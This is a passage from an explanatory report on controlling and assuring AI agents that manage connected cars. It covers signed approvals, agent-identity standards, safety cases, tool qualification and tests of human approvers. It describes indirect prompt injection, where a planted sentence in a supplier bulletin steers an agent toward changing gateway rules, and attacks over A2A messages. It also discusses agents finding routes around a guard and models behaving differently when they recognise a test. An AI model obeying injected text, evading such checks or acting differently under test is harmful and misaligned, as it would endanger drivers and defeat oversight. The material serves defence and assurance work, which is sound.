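Engineer A's approval should be valid only for the change she saw. It therefore has to be a signature over the action, the file's hash, the five vehicle numbers and an expiry time. If the agent replaces one car with another, the signature no longer matches.

In Salfeld-Nebgen's design for controlling high-risk actions, the approval system first issues a random identifier for the declared action, and every attestation must contain it. The system therefore refuses yesterday's test result for today's command, even if both commands look the same. It also issues a signed receipt after each action, which the next action can require. For example, a release to a hundred cars could require the receipt from the first five.

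The description that people sign needs a fixed format, because otherwise two programs might list the same five cars in different orders and calculate different hashes. SUDP, one of the systems in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), binds approval to a standardised description. A carmaker could generate the approver's screen from that description, so that the engineer sees what they are signing instead of the agent's summary, which might differ. The identity service can send the request directly to the engineer's registered phone, without passing it through the agent.

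Each approval should work only once. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) issues a single-use credential only after it has checked that the evidence is still fresh and has reserved room within the agent's limits. The reservation prevents simultaneous requests from jointly exceeding a limit. Suppose agents may change 100 cars a week and have changed 95, and two agents each ask to change five more at the same instant. Each request fits the limit on its own, but together they would bring the total to 105. The system can avoid this by deducting the first five before it answers the second request, which it then refuses.

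Expiry times depend on the car's clock, which may be wrong. The car can avoid relying on its clock by sending a fresh random number that the command has to include. A command recorded last week would contain the wrong number, so the car would reject it.

### The state of the standards

NIST is still working out how to handle agent identity. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), outlines a project on distinguishing agents from people, linking an agent to its user and tracking where prompts and input data came from. Two of the three possible use cases resemble a carmaker's: agents that recommend or take security actions, and agents that develop and deploy software. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as how to bind an agent's identity to that of a human approver. The initial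 project would exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk for November 2026, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as "planned". NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a request for more, but no practical guide yet.

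The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft submitted to it, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), recommends applying existing standards instead of inventing new ones. The main one is OAuth 2.0, a common way to give a program limited access to someone's account. WIMSE, an IETF working group on identities for programs, adopted the draft, and a successor draft replaced it in September 2026. Adoption means that the group will work on the text, not that it agrees with it. According to the minutes of a June meeting (IETF, 2026), one supporter said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and that the relation between WIMSE and OAuth was unclear.

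Too many proposals may now be a bigger problem than too few. Minutes of an OAuth meeting two days earlier (also IETF, 2026) report 32 drafts on agents and delegation within six months, which a participant had found and sorted using Claude. Some would help a carmaker directly if they became standards. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026) proposes agent identifiers that nobody may reassign, so "SOC-3" in a ten-year-old log could not refer to two different agents. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) want audits to connect a user's intent with the delegation, the authorisation and the action that followed.

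A carmaker can give its agents their own accounts and short-lived tokens without waiting for any of this. Building its own delegation format is risky, because its suppliers may later adopt a different one.

### When a message becomes a command

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so text from a stranger can act as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the example, a document that looks like a supplier's service bulletin might contain a sentence telling AI systems to treat certain diagnostic traffic as an attack and tighten the gateway rules. The agent looks for an explanation of the odd requests, reads the document and proposes the change. It has a valid token, the file is genuine, and the engineers see a plausible reason. Every later signature is correct, although an outsider chose the action.

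Attacks of this kind work on products in use. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, 2025) rated 73 percent of the threats to users of such assistants as high or critical, and estimated that protections Google has since added could make the remaining risk much lower.

In *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants*, Stappen, Turan and colleagues (2026), from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, examine what happens when a car's assistant exchanges A2A messages with outside services, for example to book a restaurant. The protocol authenticates the sender but leaves the receiving agent to check the content, so a message from a genuine partner whose agent an intruder controls looks legitimate. A2A also has no marker to distinguish a person's instruction from another agent's, and both reach the model with equal privilege. The researchers warn that structured messages can increase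 the risk, since developers may skip the checks they would apply to free text.

Their analysis separates the route by which harmful text reaches an agent from the event that makes the agent read it. The text can sit in a mailbox or in the agent's memory until a harmless question leads the agent to read it. An investigator who reads only that night's messages could therefore miss the source. Stappen and colleagues have published a program that searches a diagram of a system for such routes. It shows whether a route exists, not how likely an attack is to succeed, and they have not yet validated the approach on production systems. The weakness in A2A follows from the protocol's design, so it does not depend on that validation.

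In one attack the paper describes, a manipulated message leads the driver to make the harmful request aloud. A perfect record of origin would then correctly identify the driver as the source. Stappen and colleagues add that drivers have less attention to spare and may confirm requests they would otherwise question. A fixed rule about the state of the car still works in this case.

### Labels that survive a summary

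A maker can label everything an agent reads with its origin, such as "supplier document, sender verified, content unchecked". The program that fetches the document should attach the label, because text in the document might cause a model to drop or change it.

Labels tend to disappear when an agent summarises. For example, one agent may condense nine internal engineering notes and one outside bulletin into a paragraph, which is all a second agent reads. Without a label, the bulletin's advice looks like the manufacturer's own policy. The summary should therefore carry the least trusted label among its sources, and so should any message or memory note derived from it. This matters most for memory, because a note can remain after every trace of its source document is gone. Eslami and Yu warn that small distortions in an agent's stored data can change a vehicle's behaviour without setting off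 standard detectors.

Under strict labelling, nearly everything soon has the lowest label. An agent in a security operations centre reads logs from cars that may be under attack, and if it could never act on untrusted information, it could never respond to an intrusion. A more workable rule lets the agent use outside information as evidence, but not to determine permissions or the target list. For example, strange log entries from sixty gateways may trigger a playbook that people approved in advance, but a sentence inside one of those logs may not add a car to the target list.

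Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich tested a stricter version of this idea in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone. Another processes the untrusted material but has no access to tools, and ordinary code tracks where each value came from. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a test of office-style agents, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. That loss is modest for such protection, but the user's request usually determines what an office agent should do. A security agent often has to choose its next step based on what it finds in the logs, and nobody is known to have tested the method on such agents.

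### The gateway configuration from request to installation

The steps below use the times from the example's audit trail.

| Time | Step | Proof of origin | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | CODE-2 drafts GW-7.3; engineers review it; the maker builds, tests and signs it | Attestations with matching hashes; signature from the offline image keys | The reviewers and the test bench missed a fault |
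| 02:05 | SOC-3 finishes reading the gateway logs | Label: "vehicle data, suspect gateways" | An intruder forged the logs |
| 02:14 | SOC-3 proposes GW-7.3 for five cars | A ten-minute token naming the agent and the person it acts for | The agent misread the evidence |
| 02:41 and 02:46 | Engineers A and B approve | Signatures over the file's hash, the five cars and an expiry time of 03:00 | They did not look closely |
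| 02:47:10 | The guard uses the approvals, and the director signs command 9F2C | Single-use credential; director's signature, valid for 60 seconds | A car has started moving since the last check |
| 02:47 | The cars check the file and the command | The same hash in both repositories | A compromised gateway skips the check |
| After 02:47 | The ECUs behind four gateways confirm that they still receive their messages | Signatures from those ECUs | The test messages did not include the one that matters |

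SOC-3's token expires at 02:24, before either engineer has answered. This doesn't block the command, because the guard sends it under the engineers' approvals. If the agent could keep its token valid for as long as people took to decide, anyone who stole the token could use it for the same half hour.

The check in the gateway is the weakest step. A separate security chip can help by starting only software with a valid signature and by signing a report of what it started. But if an intruder altered a program only in working memory, the stored file would stay intact and the report would look normal. The maker gets better evidence from the ECUs behind the gateway, because an intruder would have to compromise them as well.

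### Country of origin as a separate test

A US Department of Commerce rule of January 2025 also bars companies from importing or selling certain connected vehicles if the software that connects them to the outside, or the software of their automated driving system, comes from a supplier that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. The rule applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not cover a city bus like the one Ruter tested.

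A program can pass either kind of test and fail the other. A telematics program with flawless attestations fails the American rule if a Chinese-controlled supplier wrote it, while a carelessly reviewed program from a supplier in Ohio passes. The rule addresses the risk that a foreign government might order a supplier to misuse its access. Checking signatures would not reveal this misuse, because the supplier would sign the harmful update with its own genuine key.

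Importers and manufacturers must declare that they comply and keep the supporting records for ten years. Build attestations could help because they link each file to whoever made it. It is not clear who counts as the developer under the rule when an agent writes the code. An American engineer might use a Chinese open-weight model on the company's own servers to write telematics code. The supplier would be American, but a Chinese company would have trained the model. The rule refers to persons who design, develop or supply software. On a plain reading, that person is the engineer's employer, though a cautious manufacturer would ask the department first.

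### Genuine and still dangerous

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file through its own channel to the customers it was meant for, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Nobody has suggested that an outsider sent Jeep's update. Better proof of origin would not have prevented either failure, although good records of who received a file make a recall faster.

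A maker can refuse to sign any file that lacks an attestation from the test bench, but that attestation covers only the tests run on the bench. For example, a bench test of Jeep's telematics unit alone, without the hybrid drive, could have produced a truthful attestation of "passed".

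## How is the whole arrangement assured?

Guards, logs, signatures and human approvals fail in different ways, so a carmaker needs good reasons to believe that together they prevent harmful actions on cars. Engineers call establishing those reasons assurance. The University of York, in its method for autonomous systems, describes the goal as "justified confidence", which a maker establishes with a compelling safety case. Evidence justifies confidence only if it would have looked different had the system been unsafe. For example, a lack of refusals doesn't show that a guard works, because a guard that is switched off also refuses nothing.

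A maker can thoroughly test a guard's fixed rules within weeks. The maker needs hundreds of planted requests to show that its approvers are reliable, and no practical number of tests can show that a language model will never propose something dangerous.

### Who checks the checker?

The maker writes the safety case because it knows the system best, but it also wants to release the product, so an independent safety assessor examines the case. According to *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case*, from the IET, a British engineering institution, the assessor first works out what the system does and how much safety depends on it, then decides how rigorous the assessment has to be. The assessor next examines the argument, the evidence and the maker's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the guidance, it is desirable to involve assessors during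 design, when they can still learn things that support or refute a claim.

An assessor who is independent only on paper adds little assurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. BAE Systems had recently completed the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the company had left many hazards unresolved, that people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not checked the work properly.

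The approval authority is the last to check and usually sees the least. It relies largely on the maker's documents and tests a sample vehicle. It may also be checking on behalf of many other countries. At a UN meeting on the automated driving rules in January 2026, Switzerland asked about a paragraph on authorities' powers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British delegate replied that the paragraph applied only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that receive it.

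### A small safety case

One claim is that no AI agent can change the gateway configuration of a moving car without valid approval. An approval is valid if two authorised engineers have checked the exact change and signed it for that specific car, and their signatures have not expired. In the example of the forty thousand cars, the engineers approve changes only for parked cars, so their approval no longer covers a car once it drives off.

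The claim is too broad to test directly, so the maker divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The maker also writes down the doubt that would defeat each claim, which safety engineers call a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for both arguments and defeaters.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
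|---|---|---|
| Only the guard can send gateway configurations to cars | A list of every key and account that cars accept; an exercise in which security testers use the agent's own access to look for another route | A forgotten workshop tool can also send them |
| The guard refuses any change without two valid signatures | Tests with missing, expired, reused and altered approvals | The agent can register a new approver or edit the guard's rules |
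| A moving car refuses a new configuration | Track tests at several speeds, including walking pace, with forged "parked" messages | The car pulls away after the check but before the new rules take effect |
| The engineers check what they sign | Planted harmful requests, on quiet and busy nights | The planted requests are easier to spot than real ones |
| All of this is still true today | Records of changes to the agent, guard, cars and staff, with the results of repeated tests | Someone changed the guard's rules after the last test |

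The maker has to answer each doubt or accept that the claim is weaker than it looks. For the third sub-claim, the car could read its wheel sensors again at the instant it switches to the new rules. Testers would then have a car pull away half a second before that instant and confirm that it keeps the old rules.

The argument can also fail when every sub-claim is true. For example, a full software update for the gateway may contain its own message rules. If the guard treats the update as software and not as a configuration, an agent could change the rules without triggering any of the checks in the table. An assessor should therefore ask both whether the listed tests passed and what else could change the gateway's behaviour.

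*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of support for a claim: a sound written procedure and proof that people follow it. For the first sub-claim, the maker might have an excellent procedure for withdrawing old keys and still have an active key belonging to a supplier it stopped using in March. A best-practice document from AVSC (2025), an industry consortium for automated vehicles, similarly aims to make assessments of safety cases structured and repeatable. Both documents are about automated driving, but their methods would work for an agent in the back end.

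An assessor should not average the results, because ten thousand passed signature tests do not make up for one workshop tool that needs no signature.

### A coding agent under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 already has a procedure for deciding how far engineers may trust a software tool, such as a compiler. They first determine the tool's impact, meaning whether a fault in the tool could put an error into safety-related software or cause someone to miss one. If so, they estimate how likely later steps are to prevent or detect the error. They use these two assessments to assign a tool confidence level (TCL) from 1 to 3. A tool that could introduce errors is still rated TCL1 if detection is very likely, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains, and TCL1 tools need no further qualification. The tool is rated TCL2 if confidence in detection is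 medium and TCL3 if it is lower.

Siemens notes that the level depends on how the maker uses the tool, so the same coding agent can have different levels in different projects. CODE-2, the agent that drafted the lockdown configuration in the example, could be TCL1 if the test bench covers every message the brakes need and reliably exposes any rule that blocks one. TCL1 is hard to defend if the only later check is an engineer reading the file, because programmers in experiments have missed most hidden faults in agents' code.

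TCL2 and TCL3 tools need qualification. Slides by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, list four methods for TCL3 and rate each for every safety level. A coding agent has trouble with all of them:

| Method | Rating at ASIL C and D | Difficulty for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Recommended | Earlier use has to be comparable, and providers replace models often |
| Evaluation of how the developer built the tool | Recommended | Carmakers can rarely inspect how a provider trained its model |
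| Validation of the tool | Highly recommended | The same request can produce different code each time |
| Development under a safety standard | Highly recommended | Providers do not develop general-purpose models this way |

For the first method, the maker must show that people have used the tool for the same purpose in comparable cases, according to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara) lists what engineers must determine before they start, including the tool's identity, configuration, use and environment. For an agent, these details would have to include the exact model and prompt.

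Varying output does not by itself exclude a tool, because ISO 26262 classifies tools by whether they can introduce errors and whether later steps would catch them. Human programmers also write the same function differently on different days. *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (ELISA, June 2026), a presentation from NVIDIA, describes an AI reviewer of software requirements as an "ISO 26262-classified" tool with a deterministic process and non-deterministic output. But a classification only establishes how much confidence a particular use requires, and does not prove that the tool warrants it.

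LHP, an engineering consultancy, recommends treating the whole AI workflow as a tool and, in the most demanding cases, not using it until it has been qualified at TCL3. LHP would also reject work from an AI session with no recorded date, prompt or model identity, even if the work is correct. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* proposes a chain of AI tools that needs very little human intervention, but describes the concept as mainly theoretical. For now, a maker has a better chance of defending strong independent checks on the agent's output than of qualifying the agent itself.

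### Independent review of the code

ISO 26262 also requires people other than the developers to review the most safety-relevant work. 42how, a consultancy, distinguishes confirmation reviews, audits and a functional safety assessment. Reviewers examine individual documents, such as the hazard analysis. Auditors check whether the project followed its processes, and the assessor uses both sets of results to judge whether the product achieves functional safety. At ASIL D, the assessor must not depend on the responsible department for management, resources or the decision to release.

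A second AI agent would be a poor substitute for this assessor. Nobody can hold it responsible for the decision, and it may miss the same problems as the first agent if both run on the same model. It can still be useful as an additional check if people decide when it runs.

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant built on this principle. The researchers work for Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, a German car parts supplier. For each function, the assistant receives the requirement that the code must satisfy and, where there is one, a diagram of the intended behaviour. It can generate, edit and verify code. Most coding agents decide when to check their own work, but a developer using this assistant can also start a check at any time, on any code. The researchers argue that a model is badly placed to judge whether code it wrote needs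 scrutiny.

Nine developers tried the assistant for two weeks on real projects. They reported using verification more than the other two functions, including on code they had written themselves. The pilot shows that the developers found verification useful, but not that it prevented faults in cars.

The code tests also show how easily a check can lose its independence. The assistant's prompt contained the same rules the researchers later used to score its code. Its C code scored better than production code by AUMOVIO's engineers, but Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to how the checkers score code, not to higher quality. The checkers match patterns in the text and cannot follow data through a program, so the researchers say production use still requires established checking tools.

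*LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) describes checking the order of events instead. One rule rejects code that makes a car accelerate after detecting a pedestrian. A language model first extracts the sequence of events from the code, and ordinary software then applies the rule to that sequence. If the model gets the sequence wrong, the software may approve code that behaves differently from the sequence it checked. An assessor would have to test the extraction separately.

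### What the AI and autonomy standards add

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 to AI inside vehicles. It is a first edition, and ISO already lists it for revision. It helps makers build a safety argument for their particular AI system, because ISO considered detailed requirements impossible when applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Its table of contents includes categories of evidence, an example of an argument's structure, and periodic re-evaluation of the argument while cars are in use.

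The standard is a poor fit for an agent in the security operations centre. It covers how AI inside the car interacts with AI outside it, and gives field monitoring as an example of outside AI that can indirectly affect safety. It does not cover how that outside AI is developed, although makers may use the standard as a reference where no other guidance exists. It also has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so it does not settle how to classify CODE-2.

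UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its latest edition, the third, added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) gives the standard's scope, which allows a safety case to include infrastructure, services and support processes that a vehicle's safety relies on, so the case could cover an agent that updates robotaxis.

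UL 4600 does not assess how well a person supervises driving, and it leaves most security matters to a separate plan. Its lists of points to consider are deliberately incomplete, and UL warns that meeting every requirement may not be enough for an acceptable safety case.

A security agent on a server therefore falls between the standards, because it is neither a development tool like a compiler, nor an AI component inside the car, nor an automated driver. A maker can borrow methods from all three standards, but it has to make its own case for combining them. The next edition of ISO 26262 will not help soon. DPS, the Albanian standards body, lists the part on software tools as a working draft whose comment period closed in March 2026, and Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2028 as the expected publication date.

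### Five tests of oversight

To check that approvers catch harmful requests, testers occasionally send them one that looks real, such as a gateway configuration that blocks a message the brakes need. The approvers know that these tests happen, but not when. If they approve the request, a separate block keeps the file from reaching customers' cars. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

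Frequent planted requests can make the results look too good. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, published in *Nature*, people searching images for an object missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If half of all requests in a security operations centre are tests, the approvers will probably be more alert than usual.

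Testers run drills that simulate a surge, such as sixty gateway alarms in an hour, with three harmful requests near the end. They record how long the oversight team takes to give each answer and how many harmful requests it approves. A team fails the drill if it clears the queue quickly by approving everything.

In a log reconstruction drill, outsiders receive the audit trail of an old incident and have a day to establish what the agent read, who approved the action and which cars received the command. The maker then compares their answers with a sealed account of the incident. If the outsiders need help from the engineer who built the log, the trail is incomplete. In some drills the maker also removes a command from the log to see whether the outsiders find it in the cars' own records.

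The maker tests rollback on its own parked cars, because success on a test bench alone is not strong evidence that it will work in a car. It installs a configuration that blocks the connection for updates, then checks whether each car restores the old rules without help. It should repeat the test with a weak battery, with no phone coverage and with a restart in the middle.

A **staged release** starts with a small group of cars, which can expose common faults but will usually miss rare ones. The table assumes that the fault affects one car in a hundred and that the cars are chosen at random.

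| Cars in the first stage | Chance that at least one has the fault |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

The stage must also last long enough for owners to drive their updated vehicles. Jeep's faulty update installed properly and cut drive power only later, so a maker that counted successful installations would have moved on to the next stage. An agent can also be released in stages. At first it only records what it would have done, and people compare this with what the analysts did. Then it may alert analysts, and it may block a service only after that.

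Khan and colleagues propose combining many such tests in a scenario bank that covers each known risk. They would combine measurements from each scenario, such as how long the system took to detect a problem and how much harm remained, into one overall score. The score makes it easier to compare two versions of an agent, but a maker should not use it alone to approve a release, because good results on a hundred minor scenarios could hide a failure that immobilises a car on a motorway. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses different measurements for different scenarios in pre-release testing, and includes broken constraints and gaps in the logs as well as final results.

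### What 300 refusals prove

If testers plant 300 harmful requests and the approvers refuse them all, the maker can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the approvers approve at most about 1 percent of harmful requests, but not that they never make mistakes. At an approval rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent, and at higher rates it would be even lower.

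After *n* tests without a failure, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. The maker would need about 3,000 such tests to lower the limit to 0.1 percent. A single approval among the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

A maker can find out much sooner, in a week, that its approvals don't work. If approvers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the chance of three refusals in a row would be about 0.25 percent. Showing that approvals work well may take years, since 300 planted requests at two a week would take almost three. By then the maker will probably have replaced both the agent and some of the approvers.

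The 1 percent limit also depends on the tests resembling real cases. If the 300 requests are 30 variations on each of 10 ideas, and an approver who recognises one variation recognises them all, the maker has effectively run only 10 tests, and the upper limit rises to 26 percent. Attackers make the problem worse by looking for the kinds of request that the tests left out. Testers should therefore base requests on real incidents and on attempts by people paid to fool the approvers, and report results for each type of request separately.

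### When two layers miss the same thing

Suppose an agent proposes 10 harmful actions, a guard catches 80 percent of such actions, and a human reviewer catches 60 percent. The guard lets 2 through on average. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the guard's, the reviewer misses 40 percent of those 2, so an average of 0.8 harmful actions reach the cars.

In practice, some actions are hard for both. Suppose 8 of the 10 are obvious and 2 are subtle:

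| Type of action | Guard catches | Reviewer catches | Actions that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 obvious | 95% | 70% | 0.12 |
| 2 subtle | 20% | 20% | 1.28 |
| All 10 | 80% | 60% | 1.40 |

The guard and the reviewer perform as well overall as before, but 75 percent more harmful actions get through. The guard misses 2 harmful actions, and the number that get through ranges from 0, if the reviewer catches both, to 2, if it misses both.

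Anthropic's experiment suggests that the testers and the automated check tended to miss the same dangerous commands. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. They refused six, probably because some commands looked harmless to both.

A maker can reduce the overlap in what its layers miss by giving them different information. If the guard uses the wheel sensors and the engineers phone the supplier, one false message from the suspect gateway cannot mislead both. The maker should also test the layers together, because measuring each layer's catch rate separately cannot show how often both miss the same action.

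### What to retest after a change

Khan and colleagues warn of a "static guardrail problem", in which an organisation certifies a system once and then assumes it will keep behaving the same way. An agent can change without anyone modifying the car. Even a small change can have a surprising effect. For example, adding approval rules to the prompt made one model break them more often.

| What changed | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
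|---|---|---|
| The model | The agent makes the same kinds of proposals and explains them as it did before | All scenarios, several times each; planted requests in the new model's own wording; a period in which the agent only records its proposals |
| The prompt | The agent still follows its other instructions | Scenarios, above all those with prohibitions |
| A tool or permission | The agent has no route around the guard, and no harmful combination of actions is possible | The search for other routes; tests of combined actions |
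| The guard's rules | The guard still refuses everything it should | Every earlier test of the rules, plus new ones |
| The car's software | The car still reports its state correctly and can restore its old configuration | Track tests and rollback exercises |
| The approvers or their screen | People still notice harmful requests | Planted requests and drills under load |

The first three sub-claims in the gateway's safety case depend on keys, signatures and wheel sensors, so a new model does not invalidate their evidence unless it also brings new tools or permissions. A new model is more likely to invalidate the evidence about approvers, because it may write more convincing requests and so get more bad ones approved.

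A provider may update a model without changing its name, so the maker should use a fixed version and agree on how much notice the provider will give before withdrawing it. If the agent starts to misbehave at 2 a.m., the maker has no time to test a new prompt, but it can return to the last version it tested or restrict the agent to alerting analysts until morning.

Scheduled reviews also help, because a system's surroundings change even when the system doesn't. ISO/PAS 8800 includes periodic re-evaluation, as well as re-validation and re-approval after retraining. Draft UN guidance on automated driving describes safety assurance as a continuous process, but one proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would delete the term "evidence-based" from that description. Under the weaker wording, a manufacturer could decide that a yearly meeting was enough, even if nobody presented new test results.

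### Could agents get graded certificates?

Al-Refai and colleagues propose assurance for agents "analogous to the graded certification regimes" that aviation and automotive engineers use. In aviation, the worst consequence of a software failure determines how much evidence a developer has to produce. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a program has to meet 71 objectives if its failure could cause a crash, but only 26 if the effect would be minor.

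For a carmaker's agents, the lowest grade might allow an agent to read logs after tests on a basic set of scenarios. A higher grade might allow it to block a remote service, and would require planted requests, load drills and an outside assessor. A common system would save suppliers from proving the same things to every carmaker. Al-Refai and colleagues do not claim that the necessary methods exist. Among other gaps, they find that all four engineering fields they studied lack standard tests for trustworthiness and make too little use of formal verification.

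Critics of such certificates can object that testing cannot establish limits on the behaviour of a general-purpose model. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA raised a similar objection in 1993, arguing that nobody could test life-critical software for long enough to measure the required failure rates. For random hardware failures at ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one per 100 million hours. Demonstrating such a rate by testing alone would require a single system to run for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without failing. Qi and colleagues list verifying rare events in agents as an open problem.

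Language models add further difficulties. A brake controller has a limited set of inputs, but an agent may read any text that an attacker can get into a log. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though not as well as people could. Newer models may be better at it.

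These are convincing reasons not to certify a model by itself, but they are weaker against certifying one agent with stated permissions behind a particular guard. One of Bloomfield and colleagues' templates covers a system in which a safety monitor supervises a machine-learning component, and a maker can build the case for an agent in the same way. If the car refuses every new gateway configuration while its wheels are turning, the maker doesn't need to predict what the agent will propose on the motorway.

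The objection still applies wherever safety depends on the agent's judgement. No guard can make an agent notice a real attack among sixty odd gateways, and even a thousand successful drills may not include the next intruder's method. A certificate could accurately state how often the agent detected attacks in tests, but the maker would still need analysts and other detection software to catch the attacks the agent misses.
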